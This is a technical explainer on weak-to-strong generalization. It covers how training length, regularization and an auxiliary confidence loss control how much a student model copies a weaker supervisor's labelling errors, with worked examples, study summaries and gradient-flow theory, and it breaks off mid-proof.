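# Training duration and regularization as controls on how much a student model copies its supervisor's mistakes

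## What it means for a student to copy its supervisor's mistakes

A model usually learns a task from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the answers it should give. Correct answers are often scarce or expensive, so developers instead take labels from an imperfect source, such as a smaller model, a paid annotator or an earlier version of the same model. The source of the labels is called the supervisor, and the model that learns from them is the student. The student can become more accurate than its supervisor, but it can also learn the supervisor's mistakes and repeat them on new inputs. How long the developer trains the student and how strongly they regularize it help determine which happens.

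Much of the recent interest comes from AI safety. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) start from the worry that people will one day have to supervise models whose work they cannot fully check. They use a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They first train the small model on true labels (the correct answers), then train a larger model on the small model's predictions for new inputs, which are called weak labels. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on true labels to see how well it could have done with perfect supervision. They have true labels because they chose tasks with known answers, but a developer in the situation they are imitating may have none.

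### Training, and two ways of holding it back

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training compares the network's predictions on a small batch of examples with the labels, expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss L, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent, and one such shift is a step:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

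Here w is the vector of weights, ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so 32,000 examples in batches of 32 make an epoch of 1,000 steps. The student fits its labels more closely over many steps, and a large enough network can eventually fit nearly all of them, including the wrong ones.

Early stopping ends training before that point. Weight decay leaves the number of steps alone and shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each one:

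w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

The constant λ sets the strength of the pull, and a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) covers both techniques among the methods for making a network generalize.

Shorter training and regularization are usually used to prevent overfitting in the classic sense, where a network memorises individual training examples and then does badly on new ones. A developer can catch that by testing the network on labelled examples kept out of training. Copying a supervisor's mistakes is harder to catch. If the supervisor also labelled the held-out examples, a student that has learned its mistakes will match those labels better, so the check won't reveal that true accuracy is falling. Burns and colleagues note that a student can also overfit to its supervisor within the first epoch, before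 it has seen any example twice.

### Why perfect imitation gains nothing, and how a student gets ahead

A student that gives the supervisor's answer on every input repeats all of the supervisor's mistakes, so the two have the same accuracy. The training loss pushes towards this outcome because it scores the student only against the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues argue that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation. The student can therefore improve on its supervisor only if it fails, to some degree, to reproduce the supervisor's labels, which is what the loss trains it to do.

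It is not obvious why a student that fails to copy its supervisor's mistakes should end up closer to the truth. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, offers a possible Bayesian explanation: the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's crude rules of thumb than for the truth, but the large student starts with a higher prior on the truth because its earlier training on text has made the real task familiar. A post on the forum LessWrong, *weak to strong generalization* (2025), compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos and learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. According to the post, a strong enough student with enough labels would eventually learn to predict the typos too, though it may first have to be much stronger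 than the supervisor, much as a computer needs far more power than an old games console to emulate it faithfully.

In one simple case, the student's improvement over its supervisor can be calculated exactly. Let f be the true function and let the supervisor's labels be g = f + e, where e is its error. Suppose the student can represent only functions in some linear space, that f lies in this space, and that training finds the member of the space closest to g in squared distance. The error can be split as e = e₁ + e₂, where e₁ lies in the space and e₂ is at right angles to it. The student then learns f + e₁, so its squared error is ‖e₁‖², while the supervisor's is ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖². The difference, ‖e₂‖², is exactly the squared distance between the student and its training labels, which is known as the misfit.

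*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) developed this account for regression, where the answers are numbers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to classification, with an extra error term when the student's possible functions do not form a convex set. Disagreement is not valuable in itself, since a student that departs from its labels by making new mistakes also has a large misfit. The identity excludes that case only by assuming that the student can represent the truth and finds the best fit available to it.

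How much of a supervisor's error a student copies depends on whether the student can represent that error, as well as on the error's size. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) give a two-dimensional example with two cases. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the larger component of the supervisors' error falls outside what the student can represent. The student's error can exceed the supervisors' because a student that cannot fully represent the truth adds an error of its own. Experiments with language models are consistent with this account. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found, across 12 pairs of models, that gains from weak labels were larger on tasks where student and supervisor were less alike. This is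 a correlation, but it is what one would expect if a student gains mainly where it has knowledge that the supervisor lacks.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose first that a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy and that its errors are random, as if someone had flipped 30% of the true labels by chance. About 70% of the labels for any given kind of input are then correct, so a student that learns the most common label for each kind can be right every time, while agreeing with the supervisor on only 70% of inputs. More data makes it easier for the student to learn the correct labels despite these errors.

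Now suppose the supervisor gets the longest 30% of the inputs wrong. Its accuracy is the same, but long inputs now all have wrong labels, so a student can learn the rule "reverse the answer if the text is long" and apply it to new inputs. This error is systematic, and training on more data labeled this way only reinforces it. Real supervisors fall between the two cases. An ideal student learns a mistake when the wrong answer is the most common label for some kind of input that the student can tell apart from the rest. It would still learn the right answer if 40% of those inputs had the wrong label, but would learn the mistake if 60% did.

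Burns and colleagues tested the distinction with simple linear classifiers on SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features that a language model had extracted from each question. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. Their agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the data were finite and the training included a light penalty on the weights. When Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors came from random flipping, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. They also tried adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor with systematic errors. The student filtered out the flips but kept the systematic errors, which brought it back to roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips.

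Whether a supervisor's error is systematic depends on the student. A pattern of errors that one model can learn may be indistinguishable from noise for another model with different features or less data.

### Measuring imitation

Agreement is the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. A copied error is a mistake of the supervisor's that the student repeats because it was in the training labels, and would not have made otherwise. The usual summary of how well the training went is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

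PGR = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − supervisor)

Each term in the PGR formula is an accuracy on the same test set. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well when trained on weak labels as when trained on true ones, and a student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0.

For example, a supervisor might answer 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no test questions correctly, while a student would reach 90% accuracy if trained on true labels. After moderate training on the supervisor's labels, the student agrees with 95% of the supervisor's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. After longer training, the student still agrees with 95% of the correct answers but repeats 70% of the wrong ones.

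| Out of 1,000 questions | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right, student right | 665 | 665 |
| Supervisor right, student wrong | 35 | 35 |
| Supervisor wrong, student repeats the error | 150 | 210 |
| Supervisor wrong, student right | 150 | 90 |
| Accuracy of the student | 81.5% | 75.5% |
| Agreement | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| PGR | 57.5% | 27.5% |

The extra training moved 60 questions from the fourth row to the third. This lowered accuracy by six points and erased more than half of the recovered gap, while agreement, which the training rewards, went up. The longer-trained student still beats its supervisor, so a student can outperform its supervisor even when it copies many of its mistakes. This student would lose its lead if it repeated more than about 88% of the supervisor's errors, because its 35 new mistakes would then outnumber its corrections.

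Accuracy and agreement are equal in the first column only because the student repeats exactly half of the supervisor's errors. With two possible answers, agreement minus accuracy equals (1 − a)(2q − 1), where a is the supervisor's accuracy and q is the share of its errors that the student repeats. If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student must have repeated some errors. The supervisor has only 700 correct answers, so an agreement of 81.5% means that at least 115 of the shared answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues often found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy in their language models.

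Agreement is the only figure in the table that a developer can compute without true labels. But a rise in it is ambiguous, because the student may be learning more of the supervisor's correct answers or more of its wrong ones. PGR is unreliable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the student trained on true labels, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. EleutherAI, which used a ranking score instead of accuracy, dropped four of its 25 datasets because all three models were close to perfect on them.

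### Shared errors that are not copied

The 300 questions in the table's third row probably include some that the student would have answered incorrectly even without the supervisor's influence, so not all of them are copied errors. The same student trained on true labels still gets 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and different models tend to get the same questions wrong.

There is strong evidence that different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13%. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even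 after allowing for a common developer or architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model.

Some of these models share a base model, and developers draw on much of the same text, so part of the overlap may be inherited from these shared sources. For 15 small models making rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between two models' errors, using measures that extreme items do not distort. It lists similar training text, the nature of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes, though an audit found that the answer key explained little.

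Part of the problem is plain arithmetic. As Goel and colleagues note, two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions, simply because both are usually right. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this with a measure named error consistency:

k = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The observed overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and the expected overlap is what their accuracies would produce if their errors were unrelated. In the worked example, k rises from 0.51 to 0.69 with longer training. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that k still depends on the two accuracies, so the correction is imperfect. On questions with more than two options, k also counts two different wrong answers as a match. The main objection still applies, because two models that find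 the same questions hard will score above zero even if neither learned from the other.

Comparing the student with the one trained on true labels answers the objection, because that model has the same architecture and earlier training but never saw the supervisor's mistakes. (Work on distillation uses a related control, a second teacher that the student did not learn from.) Suppose 60 of the true-label model's 100 errors fall on questions that the supervisor also got wrong. Its k with the supervisor is then 0.18, even though it copied nothing. Only shared errors beyond those 60 count as copying, which leaves 90 of the student's 150 after shorter training and 150 of its 210 after longer training.

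The baseline of 60 errors is an assumption, and the totals depend on it. It could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the number of errors copied after shorter training could be anywhere from 50 to 150. The increase of 60 between the two stopping points does not depend on the baseline, provided that longer training on true labels would not also have changed the comparison model's errors. Checking this requires a comparison model trained for the same number of steps as the student.

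## What happens when language models are trained longer on weaker models' labels

The worked example assumed that longer training makes a student repeat more of its supervisor's errors. The most detailed evidence that language models do this comes from experiments that Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2023. Their models share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, but the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Most of their findings about training length depend on the compute gap, meaning how much more pretraining compute the student had than its supervisor.

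"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained students on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and reward modelling. The language datasets cover subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, and the researchers converted them all into balanced yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores 50%. In the chess puzzles, the student reads a game's moves and has to produce the best next move. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The data for this task came from the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

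| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training length | 2 epochs | 5 epochs | 1 epoch |
| Examples per batch | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | Yes, by accuracy on held-out weak labels | None | None |
| Typical PGR | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | About 10%, rarely above 20% |

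Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of task and model size, but they did much worse than the same models trained on true labels. Some of that gap developed during training.

### How accuracy changed during training

Burns and colleagues tracked accuracy on true labels during training for reward modelling and some of the language tasks. When the compute gap between supervisor and student was small, accuracy usually kept rising until the end of training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The reward-modelling students were trained on each comparison only once, so they were probably learning the supervisor's general way of judging replies, including its faults, rather than memorising examples.

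Oracle stopping gives an estimate of the size of this decline. It picks the checkpoint (a saved copy of the student from some point in training) with the highest accuracy on true test labels. The researchers call this cheating, and a developer without true labels can't do it. In reward modelling, oracle stopping raised PGR by about 5 percentage points over the end of training, a large gain given that the usual PGR is about 10%. On the language tasks, it added about 15 points over the final checkpoint and about 10 over the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out weak labels. Stopping on weak labels, which a developer could do, therefore captured only about a third of the possible gain, presumably because the held-out labels also contain the supervisor's systematic errors.

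These figures are probably a little too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be higher than the true value. Suppose accuracy has levelled off and the measured values vary independently by about one percentage point from checkpoint to checkpoint. The best of ten checkpoints will then look about 1.5 points better than the average. If the student trained on true labels is ten points more accurate than the supervisor, noise alone would add 15 points of PGR. The real inflation should be much smaller, since neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and face the same test questions, and Burns and colleagues describe it as slight. Noise also wouldn't explain why accuracy falls at large compute gaps but keeps rising at small ones.

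In a more extreme case from the chess results, some large students solved fewer puzzles after fine-tuning on the labels of much weaker supervisors than they did before it. (Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a particular task.) These models had already seen many chess games in pretraining.

Oracle stopping also seems to help in a different way from improving the student's starting point. In reward modelling, the researchers first trained some students to predict the text of chatbot replies, without the preference labels. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even when they gave the comparison model the same extra training. Adding oracle stopping brought PGR to 30–40%, about as high as on the other tasks.

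A student that repeats its supervisor's errors may still hold the information needed to avoid them. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used true labels to fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe's average accuracy was 72% on the original pretrained models and 78% on models that had already trained on weak labels. The second figure was noticeably higher than the accuracy of those models' own answers, while full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to extract, even though the students did not always give them. However, the probe needs true labels, so it does not help a developer who has only weak ones.

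### The auxiliary confidence loss

If a student loses accuracy because its supervisor's wrong labels keep pulling on it, a developer could weaken that pull instead of ending training. Burns and colleagues did this with an extra term in the loss. Let p be the student's probability that the answer is yes, z the supervisor's probability, and h the student's own answer rounded to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The loss for one example is

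L = (1 − α) CE(p, z) + α CE(p, h)

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, and CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification:

CE(p, y) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

For a given target y, this is lowest when p = y. It is also linear in y, so the two terms combine into one:

L = CE(p, (1 − α)z + αh)

The student trains towards a blend of the supervisor's label and its own current answer. For each batch, the training program rounds the student's probabilities to yes or no. The datasets are balanced, so it sets the threshold to make exactly half of the batch count as yes. It then takes an ordinary gradient step towards the blend of these rounded answers and the supervisor's labels. The weight on the student's own answers, α, starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

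Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.2 for yes, which rounds to no, and the supervisor gives 0.7. In plain training the target is 0.7, so the step pushes the student strongly towards yes. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. This is slightly below 0.2, so the step makes the student a little more confident in its answer of no. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.35, which makes the student less confident in its answer but doesn't reverse it. Once α reaches 0.5, no single label can move the target past one half, however confident the supervisor is. The student can still change its answer by learning from other examples.

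The slow start matters because an untrained student's answers are little better than guesses, and reinforcing them would teach it nothing about the task. At first, the student learns almost entirely from the weak labels. Later, a wrong label has little effect if the student already rejects it, so the student is less likely to learn the supervisor's errors. Accuracy then falls less after its peak, and the exact stopping point matters less. For large compute gaps, oracle stopping beat stopping on weak labels by about 15 points of PGR in plain training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. (The earlier figure of 10 points for this comparison covers gaps of all sizes.) Noise in the choice of the best checkpoint inflates both numbers, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

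The agreement figures also support this account. The confidence loss lowered agreement mainly on questions that the supervisor had answered wrongly. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, so by the formula given earlier for yes-or-no questions, the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

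The confidence loss reinforces whatever the student currently answers, including the student's own mistakes and any errors it has already copied by the time α becomes large. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students and lowered accuracy on some datasets. Setting the threshold also requires knowing roughly how many answers should be yes, which is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

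### Larger students and different kinds of errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor on all three tasks. The trend was strongest on questions the supervisor got wrong. This surprised them, since a larger network has more capacity to fit its labels, and fitting them lowers the training loss. They describe the result as holding without early stopping, although according to their appendix, they used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training the students on the language tasks. But the chess and reward-modelling students trained to the end, and their agreement also fell with size.

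Part of this trend may not come from copying. A student close in size to its supervisor would miss many of the same questions even if it were trained on true labels, and a much larger student would miss fewer of them. Agreement on the supervisor's errors would therefore fall as students get larger, even if every student copied at the same rate. Subtracting the errors of a model of each size trained on true labels, as in the worked example, would show how much of the trend remains.

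The trend is compatible with the accuracy curves, in which the students that lost accuracy were those much larger than their supervisor. The curves show how a student changes during training, while these agreement figures show where it ends up. A large student can copy more of the supervisor's errors late in training and still repeat fewer of them than a small one. For example, it might repeat 20% of the errors at its best checkpoint and 35% at the end, while the small student repeats 60% throughout.

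The researchers suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when there is little fine-tuning data. This would make their results too optimistic about human supervisors, because a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The researchers therefore also tested errors that are easier to imitate than a small language model's.

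One experiment compared sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. Some sets had random errors, while others had wrong labels on the longest texts, on the shortest texts, or on the questions where a student trained on true labels was most or least confident. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real supervisor's errors, students often improved at first and then learned the errors. When the errors fell on the longest texts, a pattern that is easy to learn, students overfit much faster. The best time to stop training therefore depends on both the number and the pattern of errors, and a developer may not know either.

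Another experiment made the supervisor's labels trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to every question saying that the writer thought the answer was correct or incorrect. This opinion always matched the supervisor's label, so a student could reproduce the labels perfectly by repeating it. Average PGR fell from around 20% on the original tasks to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to 4.6% (±10.8 points) with the confidence loss, although the loss did help on several tasks. It probably failed on most of them because students learned the shortcut early in training, while α was still small. After that, their confident answers matched the supervisor's, and the loss reinforced them.

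### Evidence from openly available models

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct later test of training length. It used two families of small open models, GPT-2 and Pythia, and a reward-modelling task in which the model picks the less harmful of two replies. The smallest model in each family supervised three larger ones, with 4,000 weakly labelled examples. The main experiments lasted one epoch, explicitly to avoid overfitting. Training for more epochs lowered the students' accuracy towards that of their supervisors.

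Longer training also improved the students' calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. In these experiments the larger models tended to be worse calibrated than the smaller ones, but as the number of epochs rose, the students' calibration error shrank towards the supervisor's. The students also copied more of the supervisor's mistakes and became less accurate, so a developer who judged them by calibration alone would have chosen the less accurate ones.

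Yao and colleagues also proved a bound that fits this pattern:

d(truth, student) ≥ d(truth, supervisor) − C √d(supervisor, student)

Here d measures the distance between two models' predicted probabilities, and C is a positive constant. Training on the supervisor's labels shrinks the last term, which limits how far the student can improve on its supervisor. A companion bound replaces the minus sign with a plus, so a student that disagrees with its supervisor can also end up worse.

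The largest GPT-2 model eventually fell below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a larger model has more capacity to fit the supervisor's labels. Copying cannot fully explain the drop, because a perfect copy would match the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must also have made mistakes that the supervisor did not. It may have begun to memorise individual labels after several passes over only 4,000 examples. Training the same model on true labels for as many epochs would help separate the effect of memorisation from that of copying.

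EleutherAI's replication is broader but does not vary training length. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 student on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model. Training lasted up to three epochs, and the team used each student's score on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21, but the average gain was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.135). This does not contradict the original result, because EleutherAI estimates that its two models correspond to a region of the earlier plots where the confidence loss also made little difference.

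The team also tried to limit overfitting in a way that does not depend on when training stops, by using the finished student to relabel its own training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels. If the first student is better than the supervisor, a second student that copies its labels perfectly will be no worse than the first. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement. EleutherAI concluded that plain training may already be close to eliciting all the student's knowledge of these tasks. Since that training already included early stopping on weak labels, the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy was lost before or after the chosen checkpoint.

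### Cleaner labels with training length held fixed

Some work on overfitting to weak labels focuses on the labels rather than training time. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses "overfitting" to mean that a strong model has learned from its supervisor's wrong answers, and every student trains for two epochs. The students solved school-level problems from the GSM8K dataset and harder ones from the MATH dataset. Their supervisors were smaller chat models that wrote out full solutions.

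The method has two stages. The supervisor first answers each question ten times, and the researchers keep the question only if enough of the answers match. The student trains on these questions and then answers the ones the filter removed. The researchers filter its answers in the same way, add those that pass to the training set, and train a fresh copy of the student on the full set. The table shows percentage accuracy with the best filter settings for each case.

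| Student and test | Supervisor | Plain training | Filtered and relabelled | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

In the first row PGR rises from 7% to 121%, but the gap it measures is less than six points of accuracy. The settings also come from a search over many filter thresholds, compared by accuracy on true labels. A developer without such labels couldn't run this search, just as they couldn't use oracle stopping. In the first row every threshold beat plain training, with PGR between 60% and 121%. The choice mattered more on MATH, where keeping only questions on which all ten of the Llama supervisor's answers matched reduced the student's accuracy to 22.6%, below its supervisor's. Strict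 filters remove most of the hard questions, so the student has little chance to learn from them.

Filtering also shortens training, because the same number of epochs takes fewer steps when there are fewer examples. Two epochs over the 7,000 GSM8K questions take about 110 steps with the batches of 128 that Shi and colleagues used, and removing half of the questions cuts this to about 55. The second stage adds examples back, which lengthens training again, yet the best accuracy rose a little further in all four cases. Shorter training is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but training a student on the unfiltered labels for the same number of steps would have settled the question.

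On SciQ, the science-question dataset, the same approach raised PGR by only about 10 points, from 56.5% to 66.1% with a 7-billion-parameter student and from 49.5% to 60.8% with one twice as large. Removing bad labels therefore seems to help much more on some tasks than on others, as the confidence loss did.

### Where the results conflict, and what has not been tested

The studies disagree most clearly about the role of model size. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisor's errors, whereas Yao and colleagues and Shi and colleagues attribute overfitting to strong models' greater fitting ability. The number of passes over the data may explain the difference. A large model that sees each example once or twice can rely on what it learned in pretraining, while many passes over a small dataset let it fit every label, right or wrong. No study has yet tested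 this by varying model size, number of epochs and amount of data together.

It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from additional training steps and how much from additional labels. When training lasts a single epoch, as in the reward-modelling experiments, every further step brings new examples, so their effects cannot be separated. More labels can be harmful in their own right. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) cites language-model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports that, in much smaller networks, overtraining lowered accuracy when the student had 20,000 weakly labelled examples, while a student with 2,000 overtook its supervisor despite overfitting its labels.

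Comparing epoch counts between studies doesn't settle the question either, because an epoch can change a model much more in one study than in another. EleutherAI trained only a small set of added weights, at a learning rate of 0.00008, while Shi and colleagues trained the whole model at 0.00001. Each used a single rate for its students, so neither shows whether a lower rate would have the same effect as fewer steps. The accuracy curves of a single run are also an imperfect guide, because many developers lower the learning rate gradually over training. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run has spent less time at low rates than a model whose training was planned to end there.

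Most later work does not vary training length. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, trains every model for two epochs, using the default settings of OpenAI's published code. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) varies the length of pretraining instead. It fine-tunes pretraining checkpoints of two models with about 7 billion parameters on weak labels for the same harmlessness task. Students from the earliest checkpoints failed to learn from the weak labels, those from later ones improved quickly, and accuracy then levelled off. The paper attributes this limit to the supervisor's bias. More pretraining therefore helped students up to a limit, but in the experiments that varied fine-tuning length, training longer on the supervisor's labels helped at first and then often did harm.

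## Why the correct part of a supervisor's labels is often learned first

Language models trained on weak labels often became more accurate at first and less accurate later. This can happen because gradient descent learns some parts of the supervisor's labels faster than others. If it learns the correct part faster than the errors, then for a period the student has learned most of the correct part and few of the errors. This explanation is exact for models whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, and much of the theory of early stopping in weak-to-strong training builds on it.

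### Fast and slow directions

Suppose training changes only the weights on a fixed set of features. We can then split the function the student learns into independent components, or eigendirections, and follow each one separately.

Along one such direction, let g be the supervisor's coefficient and s the student's. The student produces s by putting a weight w on a feature of size √λ, so s = √λ·w. The feature's size measures how strongly it varies from one input to the next. The loss along this direction is ½(g − s)². If the steps are very small, gradient descent becomes a continuous process called gradient flow, in which the weight changes at the rate

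dw/dt = √λ (g − s)

A change in w has √λ times as large an effect on s, so

ds/dt = λ (g − s)

The number λ is the eigenvalue of the direction. The size of the feature counts twice, because a larger feature makes the slope of the loss steeper and also makes each change in the weight matter more. The gap between student and supervisor shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, which means that it decays exponentially. For a student that starts at zero, the solution is

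s(t) = (1 − exp(−λt)) g

The student's coefficient is 63% of the supervisor's at time t = 1/λ and more than 99% at t = 5/λ. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same point.

The true function does not appear in this formula, so the student moves towards the supervisor's coefficient along every direction, whether or not it is correct, and after enough time has copied all of them. Early stopping can help only if the true function lies mostly in directions with large eigenvalues and the supervisor's errors lie mostly in directions with small ones.

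### An example with two directions

A simple example has two directions, a fast one with eigenvalue 1 and a slow one with eigenvalue 0.01. The true function has coefficient 1 along the fast direction and 0 along the slow one. The supervisor's coefficients are 0.9 and 0.3, so it slightly understates the real pattern and adds a spurious one. Because the directions are independent, the supervisor's total squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10.

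| Time t | Fast coefficient (truth 1) | Slow coefficient (truth 0) | Squared error of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.015 | 0.0115 |
| 7 | 0.899 | 0.020 | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 0.900 | 0.054 | 0.0130 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| No limit | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.10 |

The student becomes more accurate than its supervisor at about t = 1.4. Its error is lowest a little after t = 7, at about a tenth of the supervisor's, and then rises slowly but never exceeds the supervisor's. The exact stopping time matters little here because the two speeds differ by a factor of 100. Stopping anywhere between t = 4 and t = 20 keeps the error below 0.014.

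The squared distance between the student and its labels falls from 0.078 at t = 7 to 0.012 at t = 100, so the training loss keeps improving while the true error more than quadruples.

The student has no information about the truth beyond the supervisor's labels. It improves on the supervisor because its features favour some functions over others, much like the prior in EleutherAI's Bayesian explanation. A penalty on the weights has a similar effect to stopping training early, since both shrink the directions the student learns slowly more than those it learns quickly.

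### Networks with random features

The example assumes that the errors are slow to learn. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks in which this follows from the set-up. The bottom layer has fixed random weights and turns the input into a list of features. Training adjusts only the top layer, which forms a weighted sum of these features, so the formula above applies exactly.

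Medvedev and colleagues asked whether a student could improve on its supervisor simply by being larger, without the pretraining that language models have. Their student differs from the supervisor only in width, meaning it has many more random features. The supervisor trains on true labels with unlimited data, so all of its errors come from having too few features. The student starts from zero, trains on the supervisor's labels for an unlimited supply of inputs, and stops early.

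If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the eigendirections are patterns called spherical harmonics, which play the same role on a sphere as sine waves do on a line. Each has a degree that measures how rapidly it varies, and those of degree 1 are linear functions of the input. Eigenvalues fall as the degree rises, so the student learns smoother patterns first.

Each random feature mixes patterns of many degrees, from smooth low-degree ones to finer high-degree ones. Training can set a narrow supervisor's weights so that the smooth patterns add up to a smooth target, but the supervisor has too few features to cancel all the finer patterns, and the remainder is its error. The student is wide enough to reproduce these remaining patterns, but it learns them slowly.

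Let L be the supervisor's squared error, scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, Medvedev and colleagues proved that a student stopped at a suitable time has an error of at most the order of L^1.49. The theorem requires the supervisor to have at least about d^(2k) units for a target of degree k and inputs with d dimensions. For a simpler network with linear units, they proved an exponent of 2. If L is 0.01, these exponents give student errors of roughly 0.001 and 0.0001, ignoring constant factors.

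In simulations, the student's lowest error followed a power law with an exponent of 1.85 in one set of runs and 2.03 in another. Both are well above 1.49, which suggested that the 1.49 came from the method of proof. Later work on the same networks supports this.

Without early stopping, the advantage can disappear completely. Zeinalpour and Najafi proved that, in the version with linear units, a fully trained student reproduces the supervisor exactly if it has more features and more training examples than the input has dimensions.

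### A limit on how far the student can improve

The two-direction example also shows where the exponent of 2 comes from. The supervisor in that example could not reduce its error by scaling its whole output up or down. Multiplying both of its coefficients by c makes its squared error (1 − 0.9c)² + (0.3c)², which is lowest at c = 1. The best supervisor of a given width always has this property, since training could otherwise have reduced its error by rescaling its output.

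Scaling up such a supervisor's output would bring it closer to the truth along the fast direction but would also enlarge the spurious part. For a target of size 1, the best trade-off gives the supervisor a coefficient of exactly 1 − L along the truth, which is 0.9 in the example. A student that keeps this coefficient but drops the whole spurious part still falls short of the truth by L, so its squared error is L². In the example, that is 0.01, close to the student's best value of 0.0106.

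Medvedev and colleagues proved that no stopping time can do much better than this. The student's squared error is always at least three quarters of L².

The proof uses geometry. Treat every function as a point in space, with the root-mean-square difference between two functions as the distance between them. In this set-up, the student always consists of the supervisor's components, each multiplied by some factor cᵢ between 0 and 1. If gᵢ are the supervisor's coefficients and sᵢ = cᵢgᵢ the student's, then

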